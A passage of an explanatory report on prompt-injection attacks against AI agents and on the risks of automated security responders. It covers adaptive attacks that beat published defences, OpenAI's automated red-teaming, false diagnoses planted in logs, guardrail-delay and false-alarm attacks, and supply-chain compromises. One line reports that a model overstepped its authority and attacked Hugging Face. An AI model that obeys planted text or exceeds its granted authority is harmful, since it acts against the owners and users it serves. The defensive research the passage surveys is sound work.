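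The altered attacks were chosen in advance, so nobody in this experiment studied the new defence and tried to beat it. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If an attack worked half the time before the fix, a 93.6% reduction would leave a success rate of 3.2%, and an attacker with 100 independent attempts would have a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. A chatbot's provider can ban a user who keeps trying, but someone planting prompt injections can spread them over many web pages without opening an account.

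Peng and colleagues also assumed that the provider could recognise a successful jailbreak after the model had answered. With an agent, the evidence of a successful attack may be a payment the agent has already made, so even the first successful attack can be expensive.

### When attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection still work when attackers respond to them. The original papers had reported that most of these defences let almost no attacks through. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, gave automated attackers plenty of computing power and let them revise each attack based on the defence's response. It also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences.

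| Kind of defence | Number tested | Attack success after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the model's prompt | 3 | Over 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detector | 4 | Over 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Hidden test that an injection should disturb | 2 | Every case for one; 76% for the other, or 95% when the attacker knew its design |

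The same defences had performed very well against fixed attacks. Two that added instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard benchmark, and one model trained to resist prompt injection failed on only 2%. Testing these defences on old attacks had shown almost nothing about how well they would handle new ones. Guardrail rules that a system writes after an incident have the same problem, because each rule is usually first tested on the incident that produced it.

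Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker by setting no tight limit on computing power and, in some tests, revealing the detector's confidence score. Someone planting instructions on a website usually learns much less about why an attempt failed. The results therefore show that determined attackers can beat these defences, but not how many real attacks would succeed. Still, human competitors succeeded in every scenario, even with limited information, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time in one subset.

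Detectors still have some value because they are easy to install and stop careless attackers, but the attacks got past combinations of them as well. Making detectors stricter would block more legitimate work, because many successful injections looked like routine office messages.

### OpenAI's discover-and-fix loop

Nasr and colleagues identified one kind of training that has held up better in image recognition research. The developer generates new attacks against the current version of the model throughout training, instead of using a fixed collection. This has given real protection, at least against the kinds of attack used in training. OpenAI has built a similar process for its agents.

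OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company protects the agent in its Atlas web browser. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent by trial and error. The model tests an attack on a simulated copy of the agent, receives the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes this model will find weaknesses before they do. Staff can also feed in attacks they observe in real use.

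When the attacker finds a new class of successful attack, OpenAI trains the agent's model against it and improves the surrounding safeguards. In one simulated attack, a user asked for an out-of-office reply and the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. By December 2025, OpenAI had given all Atlas users a model trained on attacks found this way. It did not publish attack success rates before and after the update, so outsiders could not tell how much the update had helped.

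OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a successor and does report figures for it. OpenAI trained an attacking model called GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red earned rewards for successful attacks, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting those attacks while still finishing the user's task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find stronger and more varied attacks. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

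GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of test scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on, while human attackers broke it in 13%. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, and on OpenAI's hardest test for such attacks it failed one-sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One class of attack that had worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 now worked less than 10% of the time. OpenAI says the model's ordinary abilities did not suffer and that it did not become more likely to refuse legitimate requests.

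These results are a partial answer to Nasr and colleagues. GPT-Red adapts to its targets, which makes it a much harder test than a fixed list of attacks. But the 0.05% figure measures resistance to the attacker whose attacks were used in training, and OpenAI gives no comparable figure for outside experts with time to study the new model. Nobody can say how well the training holds up until an independent team attacks GPT-5.6 Sol as persistently as Nasr and colleagues attacked the 12 earlier defences.

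Even the reported failure rates could still allow a lot of harm. At a rate of 0.05%, an agent that faced a million attacks would follow about 500 of them. A known class of attack still works up to 10% of the time, and a software flaw that could be exploited that often would not count as fixed. The improvement also protects only owners who adopt the new model, since GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced up to GPT-5.5. An agent that resists strangers' instructions can still exceed its authority on its own. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that attacked Hugging Face that same month.

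### Comparing the two kinds of fix

| | Software patch | Behaviour fix |
|---|---|---|
| Can a team test whether it works? | Yes for a known exploit, though other routes may remain | Only as a failure rate, over many attempts by attackers who adapt |
| Does it cover the whole class of flaw? | Sometimes, if it repairs the cause or adds a check everywhere | No known fix does |
| What new problems can it bring? | Crashes, changed results or a new vulnerability | Wrongful refusals, blocked work or changes to unrelated behaviour |
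| What can undo it? | A later change to the code | A new wording, or a new version of the model |

Wrongful refusals are easy to overlook because each fix adds only a few. If an automated system writes a guardrail rule after every incident, and each rule independently blocks a random 0.1% of harmless sessions, one rule would interrupt 100 of a company's 100,000 daily sessions. After 50 incidents, the rules together would interrupt nearly 4,900. A team therefore needs to test all its rules together on ordinary work, as well as each new one, and remove rules that a better fix has made unnecessary.

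Fixes to code and fixes to models both need retesting after later updates. A developer tidying up the PDF reader could accidentally restore the old way of measuring titles, and a retrained model could lose some of its resistance to an earlier attack. Keeping every past attack and replaying it on each new version is an easy way to catch this. For a model, the team has to replay each attack many times, because one refusal doesn't show that the next attempt will fail.

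The case for automated patching is stronger for ordinary software flaws, especially textbook ones with a working exploit and good tests. Even for these flaws, about one in five patches from the best agents in Team Atlanta's test were wrong despite passing every automatic check. A team can let software write and test the patch immediately, then keep the virtual patch in place while someone reviews the change and an attacking program tries to bypass it.

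A fix to an agent's behaviour is a much weaker reason to restore a dangerous permission, because an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. Narrower permissions limit the damage from a successful attack, however the attacker words the request.

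## Whether attackers can exploit an automated defence

The software that isolates and repairs a compromised agent reads untrusted text and holds credentials, just as the agent does. Attackers can therefore try to turn it against its owner by planting false evidence in the logs it reads, setting off its alarms, stealing its credentials or tampering with the updates it installs. Critics of automation object that a company ends up with a second agent to protect, with more power than the first.

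### False evidence in the logs

Logs contain a lot of text that outsiders chose. The server usually records the username someone typed in a failed login, and it records the address when someone requests a page that doesn't exist. A language model reading the log may treat this text as information about the fault.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, tested whether attackers can exploit agents that diagnose and repair faults in IT systems. Their attacker had no inside knowledge and could only send requests to a public website. The attack software sent requests that would fail, so that the website logged the errors with text from the requests. That text gave a false cause for the errors and recommended a harmful repair. The burst of errors also triggered the alert that started the agent, which read the planted text while looking for the cause.

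The targets were a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking service, all built for testing. Each ran with two kinds of agent and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to add a malicious source of software, return to a version with a known flaw, or weaken a security setting. The agents chose the attacker's repair in 90% of 180 trials. The rate was lowest for the hotel service, at 82%, because attackers could plant text there only in web addresses, where encoding garbled it. A language model judged the outcomes. Pasquini and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no errors, which is consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%.

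Pasquini and colleagues tried ten standard versions of prompt injection, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, in the easiest of these settings for an attacker. None succeeded, and the agent recognised just over half of the attempts as malicious. The false diagnosis worked because it fitted the agent's task of finding a cause and a repair. Prompt injection detectors from Microsoft and Meta missed every case of it, and a third detector caught 15%.

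The agents often added true details that the attacker had not supplied, such as the exact server version, to the false diagnosis. Anyone approving the repair would have read a specific, convincing explanation.

Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence, AIOpsShield, which removes outsiders' text before the agent reads the log. During set-up, the owner sends requests containing a unique marker and searches the logs for it to find every field that an outsider can fill. From then on, the software replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell when one user caused many errors.

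None of the attacks succeeded when Pasquini and colleagues repeated them against this defence. On 12 tasks with no attack, each run three times, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the defence and 18 without it. But nobody tried new attacks aimed at a field that the set-up had missed. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the defence may fail on logs with no regular structure, and that it does not protect against malicious tools or compromised suppliers. Without the defence, the attack worked 96% of the time on GPT-4o and 84% on GPT-4.1, but both models are now old and current ones may resist it better.

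Removing text written by outsiders works for IT faults because that text seldom helps to find the cause. A security responder often needs the text because it is the attack. The heating shop's pipeline detected the theft partly by finding the recipient's address in the web page. Replacing text with labels would preserve that match, since the address would have the same label in both places. But it would also remove the hidden instruction, which the pipeline needed to work out how the attack had happened.

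In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested a language model that reads logs as a security analyst would. They planted several kinds of text in synthetic records of attacks, then counted how often the model missed an attack, played it down or advised doing nothing. This happened 26.6% of the time without a defence, and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which limited the model to a few fixed answers. These averages include some planted text that almost never worked, so a competent attacker would succeed more often.

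Summaries were the most vulnerable. The most effective text distorted 96% of them without a defence and 38% with fixed answers. Most of the distorted summaries left out or downplayed the attack without calling the activity harmless, so a check for false all-clears would have missed them. The model tested, GPT-4o-mini, is dated, but the result also matters for human approval because an approver who reads only the summary will make the same mistake as the model.

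### Alarms set off on purpose

Attackers can trick a defence that automatically stops suspicious activity into stopping legitimate activity. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, demonstrated this on filters that screen requests to a language model. They added about 30 characters of harmless-looking text to users' requests, and Meta's filter Llama Guard 3 then rejected more than 97% of the altered requests. The attack required the filter's internal parameters and a way to alter the template that a user's software adds to each request. The immediate threat was small, because anyone with that much control over a user's software could do a lot of other harm.

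Agents have made this kind of attack easier because their work involves fetching text written by strangers. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on guardrails that use a language model to check each action before the agent takes it. Text in a web page or file made the guardrail keep extending its safety analysis. In the worst case, the delay grew 148-fold, which would turn a two-second check into one of almost five minutes. The text was developed against one small open model but also worked on eight others, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini. If several agents share a guardrail, one document containing such text can delay them all.

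An owner can set a time limit on each check, but must then decide what the agent does when a check runs out of time. Attackers who can delay the check can get past the guardrail if the agent goes ahead, or halt its work if it stops. Zhou and colleagues tried several defences and found that none solved the problem. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent continue with harmless steps, such as reading a public page, and stop it before any action it cannot undo.

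Attackers can exploit containment in the same way. After one injection, the heating shop's pipeline withdrew the email tool from every copy of the agent for about 27 minutes. An attacker who found a new way to trigger this response every half hour could keep the tool unavailable about 90% of the time without stealing anything. Suspending only the affected session would avoid most of this disruption.

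Containment can also hide an attack. In tests by Nyberg and colleagues, when the defender blocked a machine from other parts of the network, it also cut off that machine's security alerts. An intruder could then work there unobserved, though with less chance of reaching other machines. Responders need a separate connection that carries only telemetry and stays open during containment.

*SecODD* (2026), a proposal for setting limits on autonomous defences, describes a hypothetical responder that mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware and cuts off a server that customers need. Its remedies include requiring two independent signs of ransomware, and suspending the responder's authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of system. Suspension would limit accidents, but attackers could set off false alarms until the responder lost its authority, and then attack. A safer response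 to repeated false alarms would be to restrict the responder to milder steps, such as pausing single sessions, and call a person.

False alarms do more lasting damage when the defence learns from them, because a guardrail rule written after a staged incident stays in force, whereas a paused session can resume. An attacker could stage incidents that resemble ordinary work, so that the new rules block that work. AIR is vulnerable to this because nobody approves the rules it writes. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) describes a related attack in which someone keeps falsely reporting that a secure code library has failed, until a coding agent starts recommending a malicious one. The paper suggests checking, among other things, whether a single source accounts for most of the bad reports.

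### The responder's credentials

An automated responder needs wide access. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an experimental defender agent had administrator credentials, a full description of the network and access to the monitoring systems. It could change firewall rules, stop programs, replace credentials and isolate machines. An attacker who took over such an agent could skip most of the work of a break-in and might also be able to suppress alerts.

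Attackers already target conventional tools with this kind of access. Jones and Foulger (2026) report in *When Trust Becomes the Attack Surface* that in March 2026, attackers took control of outdated Quest KACE appliances, which companies use to manage their computers, and used them to send malicious programs into company networks. In the same period, a group called TeamPCP put malicious code into Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. The code stole database passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets. Jones and Foulger work for Darktrace, which sells attack detection, and they rely partly on other companies' reports.

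Neither tool is an AI responder. A responder built on a language model would have the same kind of access and an extra weakness, since text in a log could influence what it does.

An owner can reduce the danger by giving the responder its own identity, with only the permissions that containment requires. It might, for example, be able to pause sessions and revoke tokens, but not issue new tokens, read customer records, install software or change its own permissions. An attacker who stole that identity could interrupt the service but could not copy the customer database. A second identity could install tested patches, with permission to do so only during a repair. People also need an emergency account that the responder cannot revoke, or an attacker could lock them out.

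*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a cloud-engineering system that combines separate identities, limited permissions and isolation. In its evaluation, every run ended in a verified deployment or a logged failure after a limited number of attempts. This is good evidence that such limits can prevent runaway repairs, but resisting an attacker who has stolen the agent's identity is a harder test.

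### Updates that carry the attack

A defence that installs every new version immediately will also install malicious ones. On 31 March 2026, attackers took over the account of the lead maintainer of Axios, a JavaScript library with about 100 million downloads a week, and published two malicious versions. These versions brought in another package, which installed a remote-control program on Windows, macOS and Linux and then deleted traces of the installation. Jones and Foulger report that on 22 April a malicious package for the password manager Bitwarden was available for only a short time, so even a one-day wait would have kept it out.

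The Quest KACE attacks show the opposite danger. A patch already existed, and attackers got into the appliances whose owners had not installed it.

One of these risks can be much larger than the other. Suppose one new version in 10,000 is malicious, and other people expose nine in ten of those within a week. Waiting a week then avoids a 0.009% chance of installing malicious code. If attackers are already using a flaw and have a 1% chance each day of reaching the company, the same wait adds a risk of almost 7%, about 750 times as large.

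Waiting to install a version that fixes no security flaw adds almost no risk, and the small benefit of each wait adds up over many installations. A company that installs 12,000 new versions a year would expect to install about one malicious version a year without the wait, and one every eight years with it.

A sensible policy therefore treats security fixes differently from other updates. The waiting times below are illustrative.

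| New version | When to install it | What to do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Adds features or fixes ordinary bugs | After seven days, in stages | Keep the current version |
| Fixes a security flaw with no known attacks | After two days, in stages | Apply a virtual patch or reduce the program's access |
| Fixes a flaw that attackers are using, in a system they can reach | Immediately on a test group, then everywhere within hours | Apply a virtual patch or take the system off the internet |
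| Claims to fix a security flaw, but nobody independent confirms it | As for an ordinary update | Ask the supplier through another channel |
| Turns out to be malicious | Never | Remove any installed copies, restore a clean system and replace every credential they could read |

Independent confirmation matters because an attacker who controls a maintainer's account can label a malicious version an urgent security fix. The pipeline should check for a notice that the same account cannot edit, such as an entry in a public vulnerability database. Confirmation takes time, and Jones and Foulger note that the official US list of exploited flaws included the KACE flaw only after attacks had begun. A virtual patch can protect the system while the team checks.

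Waiting helps only if someone examines the new version in the meantime. Researchers and automated scanners can do this without installing it on a live system, so the policy can still work even if most companies wait. The policy fails against malicious code that stays inactive until the waiting period ends.

### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | What it prevents | What it costs | What can still get through |
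|---|---|---|---|
| Treat log content as untrusted data | Strangers' text steering the responder | Set-up for each application, and some lost evidence | Text in a field that the set-up missed |
| Pass fixed fields instead of free text | Hidden instructions and false explanations | Details that fit no field | A false value in a permitted field |
| Give the responder its own limited identity | A thief using it to read data or install software | More accounts to manage, and a slower handover to repair | Misuse of the actions it may take |
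| Cap disruptive actions per hour | One deception shutting down the whole service | Slower containment of a real mass attack | An attack that begins after false alarms have used up the cap |
| Require independent signals | Alarms forged through a single log | Later action, and some missed attacks | An attacker who can influence both signals |
| Verify signatures | Files that someone altered after release | Work to manage keys and investigate failed checks | Malicious files released from the supplier's own account |

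*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a responder that combines several of these measures. Its language model chooses from a short list of actions, such as blocking a network address or stopping a program, and supplies a detail such as the address. Ordinary software checks the format of that detail and builds the command, because the model cannot write commands itself. The system also limits the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target.

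Koutidis and colleagues simulated three kinds of attack, and the model proposed 41 actions. When an attacker guessed passwords, the model correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address 36 times. When an attacker ran a malicious program, it proposed stopping a program but named the wrong target, in a form the format check would reject. When an attacker misused a valid account, it proposed blocking an address four times instead of disabling the account. The format check could not catch this mistake, because blocking an address is a permitted action. Every action needed a person's approval and the system carried out none, so the test shows little about the effect on a live network.

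A second part of the system uses a language model to screen the log text. It raised detection of 200 planted texts from 25.0% to 94.5%, and wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. But the median time per check rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. The heating shop's 60-second hold on attachments would have been long enough for a check of that length. Using a smaller model to decide which texts needed the full check cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but detection fell to 58.0%.

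The planted texts also came from collections of jailbreak prompts. The false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues used look like routine troubleshooting, so this filter might catch far fewer of them.

A cap on automated actions can fail during a large attack, when a fast response matters most. Suppose the responder can suspend 20 sessions an hour and a malicious web page misleads the agents in 300. The other 280 sessions keep running for the rest of that hour unless a person raises the limit. The cap should therefore apply mainly to steps that affect many customers, such as withdrawing a tool from every copy of the agent, and the system should page someone as soon as it reaches the cap.

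Requiring two signals protects less against a deliberate attacker than against accidental errors, because an attacker who can write to a log that both detectors read can set off both. A better pair is the text of an incoming message and the database's record of what the agent then retrieved, because a stranger can write the message but the record changes only if the agent acts.

*Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an attacker who distorts telemetry to provoke needless countermeasures. Its security guarantees assume that at least one source of telemetry stays trustworthy. Waiting for a second signal also delays the response, and *BlueSTAR* (2026) treats the trade-off between acting early and gathering strong evidence as a basic difficulty of autonomous defence.

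A valid signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but the file may still be malicious. In the Axios attack, the malicious versions came from the maintainer's account, so a signature tied to that account might well have been valid. In the Trivy attack, the attackers moved 75 of the 76 version labels on one component to malicious code. Anyone who requested a version by one of those labels received the malicious code, but a company that had recorded the trusted version's hash could have rejected it.

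### How much of the objection remains

These countermeasures limit how attackers can exploit an automated defence but do not prevent it, because a responder has to react to evidence and attackers produce much of it. Giving the work to people would not remove the problem either, since they read the same logs and attackers can flood them with false alarms too.

The owner has more control over what a deceived responder can do. All three harmful actions in the tests by Pasquini and colleagues were repairs. A responder that could only pause sessions, withdraw tools and revoke tokens could not have taken any of them. An attacker who deceived it could still interrupt the service, which would be serious for a hospital or a payment company, but the owner could usually restore the service quickly. A thief gains little from such an interruption, though an extortionist might gain a lot.

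The objection is much stronger against automated repair. Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their short list of actions favours containment, and that patching or restoring a configuration would need a longer list or a person's approval. A longer list gives a deceived model more ways to do harm, and the same false evidence might also deceive the approver. An approval request should therefore include the original log lines and mark every part an outsider could have written.
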